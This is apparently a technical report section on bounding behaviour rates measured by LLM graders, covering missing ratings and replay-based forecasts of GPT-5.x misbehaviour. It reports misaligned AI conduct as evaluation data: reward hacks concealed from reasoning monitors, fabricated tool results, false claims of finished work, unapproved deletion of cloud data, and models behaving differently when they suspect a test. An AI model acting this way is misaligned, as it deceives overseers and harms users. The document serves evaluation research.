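A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged. Suppose outside evidence shows that sensitivity is at least $a$ and specificity at least $b$. If the grader flags a share $w$ of responses, then

$$\frac{w+b-1}{b}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\frac{w}{a},$$

and the analyst cuts the interval off at 0 and 1.

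To prove this, let $s$ be the true sensitivity and $f$ the share of harmless responses that the grader flags, so $w=\theta s+(1-\theta)f$. For a given $\theta$, the smallest possible $w$ is $a\theta$, when $s=a$ and $f=0$, which gives the upper bound. The largest is $\theta+(1-\theta)(1-b)$, when $s=1$ and $f=1-b$, which gives the lower bound. Any $\theta$ between the bounds puts $w$ between these two extremes, so some permitted $s$ and $f$ produce the observed flag rate, and the bounds are therefore sharp.

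In the toxicity application, the experts found that 65.0% of the texts were toxic.

| Grader | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bounds on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

All three intervals hold at once, so the analyst can keep only their overlap, which here is GPT-4's interval. Replacing the measured accuracies with their lower confidence limits widens this interval to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

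These intervals had to contain 65%, because Chen, Rambachan and Tamer measured the accuracies and the flag rates on the same 1,000 texts, which makes the equation for $w$ hold exactly at the true rate. The application is therefore evidence of how wide such bounds are, but not of how reliable they would be on new data.

### Grader errors and rare behaviours

Suppose a grader flags 200 responses per 100,000, with $a=0.8$ and $b=0.999$. The lower bound is $(0.002+0.999-1)/0.999$, or about 100 per 100,000, and the upper bound is $0.002/0.8$, or 250 per 100,000.

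If the grader's sensitivity were exactly 0.8 and its specificity exactly 0.999, the developer could solve for a single rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes as

$$\theta=\frac{w+b-1}{a+b-1},$$

and it gives about 125 per 100,000. The range is wider because $a$ and $b$ are only minimum values. The true rate would be 100 if the grader caught every case and 250 if it never raised a false alarm.

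At $b=0.998$ the lower bound falls to zero, because false alarms could account for all 200 flags. Lowering $b$ from 0.999 to 0.998 therefore means the flags no longer show that the behaviour occurs at all. To show with 95% confidence that $b$ is at least 0.999, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless responses with no false alarms.

Many validation sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a grader to decide whether items from different reviewers are similar, and measures the grader's specificity as 91 out of 94, or 96.8%. When the grader marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the study sets the corrected rate to zero. Similar pairs may still exist in that case, because with the grader's measured sensitivity of 87.1%, a flag rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.4%.

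The developer can often get a better lower bound by checking the flagged responses by hand. If at least 60% of the 200 flags are correct, the rate is at least 120 per 100,000, whatever $b$ is. The upper bound takes more work to check, because the developer has to look for missed cases among the 99,800 unflagged responses. If the true rate is 125 per 100,000 and the grader catches 80% of cases, only about 1 in 4,000 unflagged responses is a missed case.

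If the flags come from replayed contexts, a ratio limit of 2 on the change in contexts widens the interval from 100–250 to 50–500 per 100,000. The upper bound is then 2.5 times the observed flag rate, because of the grader's errors and the possible change in contexts.

### Accuracy on the current model's responses

A grader's errors can depend on which model it is grading, so $a$ and $b$ must hold for the current model's responses.

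Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. By this measure, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates made it look 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49 points less).

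In Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's own data, the three graders flagged an average of 61.6% of a second set of 28,194 texts. Their average sensitivity on the first set was 60.1%, so at that sensitivity they would have flagged only 60.1% of the second set even if every text had been toxic. The graders were probably more sensitive on the new texts. The bounds allow for this because $a$ is only a minimum, but they would not have allowed for a similar fall in sensitivity.

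Training can also teach a model to hide a behaviour from its grader. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly, rose by 26% in the solutions, while hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

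If a grader caught a hack only when the reasoning mentioned it, and never raised a false alarm, its sensitivity would fall from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 original hacks would become 126, but flags would fall from about 89 to 80. A developer who still used the old sensitivity would calculate an upper bound of 90 hacks and conclude that hacking had become rarer.

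The software around the grader can lose cases too. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. None of the notes affected the gate, which failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. This points more to a fault in how the judge was connected to the gate than to an inability of the judge to detect problems. But when $w$ is zero, the formula gives an upper bound of zero for any positive $a$, so a developer who assumed a sensitivity of even 1% would have reported that the agent had no defects.

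The developer can avoid relying on an old validation set by having people label a new sample of the current model's responses. If they find no cases in about 6,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 2,000 unflagged responses is a missed case. Missed cases would then add at most 50 per 100,000 responses to the 200 flags, so the upper bound is again 250.

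Human labels may also contain errors, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are then only partially identified. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives sharp bounds for the same problem in medicine. The possible values of sensitivity and specificity depend on each other, so bounding each separately gives an unnecessarily wide interval for the rate.

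### Ratings that users choose not to give

When labels are user ratings, most may be missing, often for reasons connected with the outcome. For example, a user whose order went wrong may be more likely to leave a rating than one who got what they wanted. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, narrow the worst-case bounds for this problem by having a language model score every conversation, including the unrated ones. Let $Y$ be the rating the user gave or would have given, $R$ whether the user gave it, $F$ the model's score, and $X$ any recorded features of the user. The assumption is

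$$F\perp R\mid Y,X,$$

which means that among similar users with the same true rating, the score is unrelated to whether the user left a rating. A score with this property is a *weak shadow variable*. It doesn't have to be accurate. The word "weak" refers to a further condition in older methods, which the new method drops: that the score must distinguish the possible ratings well enough to give a single answer.

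Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations fail the user. Half of the users in those conversations leave a rating, but only a tenth of the others do. The log then has 50 rated failures and 90 rated successes, so the failure rate among rated conversations is 36%. The worst-case bounds on the failure rate across all conversations are 5% and 91%, because 860 conversations have no rating.

Now a language model reads all 1,000 conversations. It flags 60% of the rated failures and 10% of the rated successes, and it flags 111 of the unrated conversations. Under the assumption, the same 60% and 10% apply to the unrated conversations, so the number $n$ of unrated failures satisfies

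$$0.6\,n+0.1\,(860-n)=111.$$

This gives $n=50$ and a total failure rate of 10%, which is correct. The rated conversations serve as a validation set for the unrated ones, so the assumption is that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups.

With more possible ratings, the equations may not have a unique solution. Let $\alpha(f,y)$ be the share of all conversations that have a rating $y$ and a score $f$, and $\beta(f)$ the share that have no rating and a score $f$. Let $h(y)\ge 0$ be the unknown number of unrated conversations for each rated one, among those with true rating $y$. Then for every score $f$,

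$$\sum_y \alpha(f,y)\,h(y)=\beta(f).$$

In the example, $h$ is 1 for failures and 9 for successes. A five-point rating and a yes-or-no score would give two equations with five unknowns, so the analyst would solve two linear programs to find the lowest and highest average rating over every $h$ that satisfies the equations. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong prove that the resulting bounds are sharp.

The analyst cannot confirm the assumption from the logs, because they don't contain the missing ratings. It would fail if the model based its score on angry wording and angry users were more likely than other users to leave ratings after equally bad service. The analyst can allow for this with a sensitivity parameter that lets $h$ vary with the score by a limited factor. In the example, a factor of 1.1 in either direction widens the answer from exactly 10% to a range of 8.1% to 12.0%.

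Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 5. The average interval for the mean rating was 0.23 points wide, compared with 2.05 without the language model's scores. The scores worked best when the prompt asked for a neutral, factual judgement, such as whether the agent had resolved the issue. When the prompt asked the model to imitate a particular customer, the scores were more likely to reflect personal traits that also affect who leaves a rating.

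But language models playing customers also determined which ratings were missing. Among conversations with the same true rating, the simulated chance of leaving a rating differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between scores, so the assumption nearly held. Real customers may behave differently. The reduction in width is therefore good evidence of what the method can achieve if the assumption roughly holds, but only weak evidence that the assumption would hold in a real service.

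The midpoints of the intervals had an average error of just 0.06 points, but a midpoint isn't always a good estimate. In a separate simulation, the sharp bounds on the mean were 3.893 and 4.132, and the true value was 3.900, close to the lower bound.

The method can also miss rare behaviours. It estimates missing cases by multiplying the rated cases by $h$, so if no rated conversation shows the behaviour, the linear program assigns no cases to the unrated conversations either. The method assumes that every outcome has some chance of being rated, but a finite log may contain no example of a very rare outcome.

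### Conversations without transcripts

A language model cannot score conversations that the developer excluded or never stored, so its labels don't cover that part of use and may contain errors in the rest.

Epidemiologists faced a similar combination of problems early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested, those who had were not typical, and nobody knew how accurate the tests were. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) puts limits on how selective the testing was and how often the tests were wrong. The resulting bounds on prevalence were narrow enough to rule out, early on, the claim that the infection was only about as deadly as flu.

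A developer can combine limits in the same way. Suppose the interval of 100 to 250 per 100,000 applies to the 80% of use that the logs represent. With no assumption about the other 20%, the rate for all use is between 80 and 20,200 per 100,000. If the developer can justify assuming that the rate in the missing use is within a factor of 5 of the rate in the rest, the interval narrows to 84 to 450 per 100,000. Evidence for that factor might come from auditing a small group of opted-out customers who agree to it.

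### Details that the logs discard

Sometimes the developer had the necessary information but kept only a summary. For the 1,000 toxicity texts, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer compared storing each grader's verdict with storing only the number of graders who flagged each text. The individual verdicts gave bounds of 49.7% to 70.7%. The counts gave wider bounds of 34.8% to 73.1%, because a count treats a flag from Claude-2 the same as one from the more accurate GPT-4. For the larger set of 28,194 texts, only the counts remained, and the bounds were 55.4% to 100%.

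*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) studies a more extreme case involving *self-consistency*, a method that asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Many logs record whether each answer was correct but not what it was, so they don't show whether the wrong answers agreed.

Suppose a log has 20 answers to a question, of which eight are correct, and the method draws nine of them at random. If all 12 wrong answers are identical, the correct answer needs at least five of the nine votes, and it wins 20.5% of the time. If the wrong answers are all different, two correct votes are enough, and it wins 97.8% of the time. The record of correct and incorrect answers is the same in both cases.

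Storing a little more information narrows the range considerably. Gui and colleagues computed bounds for four model configurations on 3,600 multiple-choice questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, with 80 stored answers to each question.

| What the log keeps | Width of the accuracy interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Whether each answer was correct | 16.3 to 33.5 |
| Also the number of invalid answers | 11.4 to 21.5 |
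| Also the number of options in each question | 7.8 to 14.0 |
| How often each answer occurred | 0 |

They also bounded the gain from using 17 votes instead of 9. Both methods use the same stored answers, so the wrong answers must agree or disagree in the same way in both calculations. This constraint made the intervals for the average gain about 78% narrower than those obtained by subtracting one accuracy interval from the other. But all four intervals still contained zero, because the actual gains were only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

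Even complete counts give an exact answer only for one way of processing the responses. In one set of older reasoning tasks, 22.6% of the outputs were invalid, and counting them all as votes for the same wrong answer instead of ignoring them changed the measured accuracy by up to 49 points. To recalculate the results when such a rule changes, a developer needs the original responses as well as the processed labels.

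## How replayed conversations predicted the behaviour of released models

Once a model is in use, a developer can check an earlier forecast by running the same graders on real responses. The best public test of this kind is the deployment simulation study that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2026. They replayed old conversations with new models and compared the resulting rates with the rates in later use. They corrected only for the response shift, so the comparison also shows how much error the other shifts can cause.

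### Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers drew user messages at random from GPT-5.2's traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If a grader flagged $K$ of $N$ replies for a behaviour, the forecast rate was $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$. The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the grader flagged no replies.

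The study covered 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern misalignment, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. The same graders labelled the simulated and the real replies. The study excluded the API, the Enterprise product and Codex, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

The researchers compared the simulation with two cheaper forecasts. One simply assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was under the previous model. The other uses the "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models), which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Failure rates on such prompts are far higher than in normal use, so the researchers converted them with a separate line for each category,

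$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta,$$

where $x$ is a model's failure rate on the prompts and $q$ its rate in use. They had only three earlier models with which to fit the two parameters, so this baseline is fragile. It also covers only nine of the content categories.

### When the forecasts were fixed

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before the release. But they planned to measure behaviour from 7 to 21 days after the release, and their sample runs from 12 to 26 March, which would put the release on 5 March, the day before they registered the forecasts. The discrepancy probably matters little, because nobody on the team looked at GPT-5.4's rates in use until 21 April.

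A more important change came on 20 April, when the researchers registered new forecasts because they had made the simulation more realistic. They had not yet seen the outcomes, but the model was already public, so the forecasts could not inform its release. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts calculation and the rate at which GPT-5.2 had fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The wrong rate had made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was.

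| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat the previous rate | p-value | Categories where it beat challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| 20 April, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the first row describes forecasts registered in March, and neither of its comparisons is statistically significant. Williams and colleagues say the last row's result against challenging prompts shouldn't count as confirmation either, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The category figures below all come from the April forecasts.

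### How close the forecasts came

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use, per 100,000 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
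| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were accurate. False statements about tools tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. But calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, became three times as common, although the simulation had predicted that it would nearly disappear. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

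Sampling error can't explain that miss. If the simulation used about 200,000 replies, as the size of the GPT-5.2 sample suggests, then 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to three cases. The 95% confidence interval for three cases runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, far below the actual rate of 35.2.

Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and realised rates was 0.91. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that distinguishes common behaviours from rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that simply reuse the previous model's rates.

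Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test, since the previous-rate baseline always predicts no change. In the content categories covered by both the simulation and the challenging prompts, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they had produced no violations from any of the models and so predicted no change. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

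An online summary by Williams and colleagues presents this 12 out of 13 as a result about GPT-5.4, but only four of the 13 changes are from that release. The other nine are retrospective. The simulation predicted all four GPT-5.4 changes correctly, and the challenging prompts predicted two.

### Why the simulation didn't beat the previous rate

The registered test scored each forecast $p$ by its average negative log-likelihood,

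$$-\big[\theta\log p+(1-\theta)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the realised rate. For a rare behaviour, the loss beyond that of a perfect forecast is approximately $\theta\log(\theta/p)-\theta+p$. A forecast that is half the true rate therefore costs about $0.19\,\theta$, which is a hundred times more for a behaviour at 300 per 100,000 than for one at 3 per 100,000.

A few common behaviours largely determine the overall result. The simulation did much worse than the previous rate on fabricated facts and better by almost the same amount on false statements about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference, and the other 17 categories together contribute little. With a p-value of 0.66, the study provides no evidence that the simulation is more accurate than the previous rate overall, nor good evidence that the two are equally accurate.

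Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. Its forecast was off by a smaller factor than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way partly guarantees that result, because the previous rate's error is by definition the amount the rate changed. A developer also doesn't know in advance which categories will change most.

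If the developer's main worry is a sudden increase, the simulation is more useful than these scores suggest, because a forecast that reuses last season's rate can never predict one.

### Contexts and environment

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's, which lets them separate two sources of error. Let $\hat\theta_{\text{old}}$ be GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's contexts and $\hat\theta_{\text{new}}$ its simulated rate on its own. The factor by which the forecast missed is then

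$$\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\hat\theta_{\text{new}}}{\hat\theta_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{contexts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\theta}{\hat\theta_{\text{new}}}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

In the first factor, only the contexts change, while the model and the test set-up stay the same. In the second, the model and the source of the contexts stay the same, so the only difference is between the replay and the real service.

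The old contexts alone caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category. The largest errors came from the environment. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21, so the environment contributed a factor of at least 8.

A bound that allowed only for context shift would therefore have failed. Even if the developer had known that new contexts would multiply any rate by at most 2.5, the upper bound for calculator hacking would have been 1.7 × 2.5, or about 4.3 per 100,000, which is an eighth of the realised rate. Collecting more conversations or studying how users' requests were changing would not have revealed the problem.

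Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their replays generated responses with different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since fixed. It seems plausible that a behaviour involving a browser tool would be especially sensitive to such a difference, though they don't trace the calculator-hacking error to a specific fault.

The context factor also includes the effect of the old model's earlier replies, which remain in every multi-turn conversation taken from GPT-5.2. That effect can't have been large in this release, unless a change in users' requests offset it. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also tried simulating several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement, but they give no figures. This is useful evidence for ordinary chat but much weaker evidence for long agent runs, where an early mistake can affect hundreds of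 later steps.

The limit of 2.5 comes from one release, over a few months in which ChatGPT's use didn't change radically. Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to a model with substantially new abilities or tools. They also found that, for the typical category, behaviour rates varied more between weeks within a deployment than from one deployment to the next, although the very largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also revised its system prompts during these periods, so the variation doesn't come from users alone. The researchers conclude that the most recent weeks of traffic would probably have been a better source of contexts than the longer periods they used.

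### Simulating both models

If replay distorts every model's rate by the same factor, a developer can cancel the distortion by simulating the old model too. The forecast is then

$$\text{old model's rate in use}\times\frac{\text{new model's simulated rate}}{\text{old model's simulated rate}}.$$

The simulated harassment rates were much too low for both models. The simulation gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real rate than the direct forecast of 36.5.

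The study already compares two simulated rates to predict the direction of a change, but not to forecast levels. Applying the formula to the nine content categories with published figures improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The distortion evidently varies too much for the correction to be reliable, though it may still be worth using where repeated tests show the same error.

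### Simulated tools

Fixing the software that generates responses doesn't restore the files and web services an agent relies on, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, drawn from those for which they could recover the full state of the code. The simulator received four kinds of help:

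- the original session, so that a repeated tool call could return its original result,
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands,
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses,
- read-only access to network services.

In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI measured realism by showing a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the simulated misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes the difference as "just about" within the error bars.

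This is real progress on the largest source of error. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

### Whether the model recognises the replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users, and this too is an environment shift. Replay has a clear advantage over hand-written tests here. A separate classifier labelled 5.4% of GPT-5.2's real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of its replayed conversations and at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests.

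The researchers also measured how often GPT-5.2 discussed being in an alignment test in its reasoning. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. The replayed rate may be lower than the real one because unexpected events in real use, such as tool errors, can prompt these thoughts. A reply in the online discussion of the work gives this explanation for replays without simulated tools.

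### Intervals from past errors

Williams and colleagues report point forecasts, with error bars only for sampling error. They don't report how wide an interval around the forecasts would have had to be to contain the realised rates, so the figures below are calculated here from their published category table. A factor-of-2 interval runs from half the forecast to twice the forecast.

| Centre of the interval | GPT-5.4 rates within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 4 | Factor needed for all 20 |
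|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | About 21 |
| Previous model's rate | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | Between 5 and 6 |

The simulation does slightly better at both interval widths, but because of one extreme miss, its interval would have to be far wider than the previous rate's to cover every case. A factor of 21 turns a forecast of 20 per 100,000 into a range from about 1 to 420 per 100,000.

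The rates for calculator hacking, extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts, and claims to have had real-world experiences fell outside the factor-of-2 intervals, and all five were higher than forecast. No forecast was more than about 1.5 times the observed rate. An interval from two-thirds of the forecast to four times the forecast would therefore have covered the same 19 categories as the symmetric factor-of-4 interval while ruling out more low values.

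None of these widths is guaranteed to work for the next release, because they were chosen to fit outcomes that were already known. For example, factor-of-2 intervals would have covered GPT-5.1's rates in eight of the nine content categories with published figures. A developer might then have expected them to cover about 90% of GPT-5.2's rates, but they would have covered only five of the nine. For GPT-5.4, they would have covered eight again.

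The 20 categories are not independent tests. They share the same conversations and software, so one fault can make many forecasts too low at once. For such shared errors, it is safer to count releases, and there are only three. Suppose the largest errors of those three releases and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering by size is equally likely. The next release then has a one-in-four chance of producing a larger error than any so far, so an interval just wide enough to cover every past error would give only 75% confidence of covering every category next time.

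That calculation is optimistic because it assumes exchangeability, which requires the next release to resemble the earlier ones. A better simulation should make large errors less likely and a new tool could make them more likely, but we can't tell from the earlier errors which effect will be stronger.

### Behaviours nobody had listed

A forecast covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to track, so Williams and colleagues also ran an automated search for new kinds of misalignment. In a retrospective test, the search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

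For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than 2.86 of every 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds, the chance that any of them is at least this common but appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, as predicted. The statistical part of the argument is sound, but the calculation also assumes that the search catches every behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample, and that assumption has much less support.

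OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the selection, although this would still miss failures that depend on a new tool and never occur in old contexts.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which one would misbehave more.

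Conversations two or three years out of date did better than might have been expected, which supports the finding that old contexts weren't the main source of the largest errors. But average errors don't show the large misses, which matter most for an interval. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the rate in use. For 95% coverage on those models, an outside auditor would have had to widen a forecast of 20 per 100,000 to a range of about 2 to 220.

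The forecasts were worst for behaviours connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors in six agentic categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. That figure can't be on the same scale as their other averages, because they report a mean error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, and an error factor can't be lower than 1. It is believable that errors were larger in these categories, but the figure of 37 is hard to interpret.

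Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives simulated rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. For example, it predicts harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. It also compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which removes any distortion that affects both equally. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer misleading claims of completed work.

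The card tests these changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If it covers about 20 categories, as the June study did, chance alone could produce around two apparently significant changes, compared with the four it reports.

OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Individual errors can be much larger than the median. GPT-5.4's forecasts also had a median error of about 1.5, but the one for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. In the GPT-5.5 check, noise could explain most of the errors for disallowed content but not several of those for misalignment.

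The card doesn't include scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had since changed so much that OpenAI considered a fair comparison infeasible. This problem recurs when learning from past errors, since each improvement to the method makes its track record less relevant. Running the old version alongside the new one for a release would preserve the comparison, but it would take more computing.

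The nearest thing to a check on these predictions comes from OpenAI's internal use of its models. Simulations of internal coding sessions predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on logs from a previous model.

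In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the method again for internal coding, but its section on the simulation doesn't report how accurate the July forecasts were. Across 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. That is a 53% reduction, but the counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 69% if they are treated as independent.

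The simulated tools were also easier to recognise than in the June study. A judge picked the real session over the simulated one 57.4% of the time. The two kinds of session therefore differ by at least 7% in total variation, although part of the difference may come from the models rather than the tools. The test gives no upper limit on the difference. Serious flags occurred in only 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks, so even a small lack of realism could change that rate many times over.

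GPT-6 Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is evidence that GPT-6 Astra is the safer of the two on those tasks, but it doesn't establish the model's rate in real use. The model might act differently in the 9.6% without the suspicion. If a developer treats that share as uncovered for this reason, the worst-case upper bound is about 9.7% of tasks, roughly 150 times the flagged rate.

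## Assumptions, sampling error and decisions when reporting bounds

Suppose another developer makes a forecast like OpenAI's. When its current model replayed logged contexts, 12 of every 100,000 responses showed a behaviour, and the developer's release standard allows at most 30. A range around the 12 bounds the current model's behaviour rate only if six conditions hold.

### Conditions for a bound on the current model

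The developer must first specify the model version and its settings, the product and its users, the period, and what counts as one case. Otherwise there is no single rate for the interval to contain. Version records can confirm which model answered which request, but data can't determine which population matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of the problem caused by an unclear unit of analysis. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of such responses among all 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

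The developer must also know the current mix of contexts or be able to bound how far it has shifted from the mix in the logs. Kaur points out that without this information, even a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The failures could all come from contexts that are very rare in the test and very common in use. If the developer assumes a limit on the ratio of any context's current frequency to its frequency in the logs, a sample of current contexts can refute that limit but can't confirm it, because a narrower kind of request may have grown by more than the limit allows.

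The developer also has to measure the uncovered share on current contexts. In the file-deletion example, an interval based on the logged mix missed the true rate. The developer can replay a sample of current contexts and count the responses of kinds that don't appear in the logs. This count doesn't test whether logged and current responses of the same kind fail equally often, and it leaves out traffic the developer never stores.

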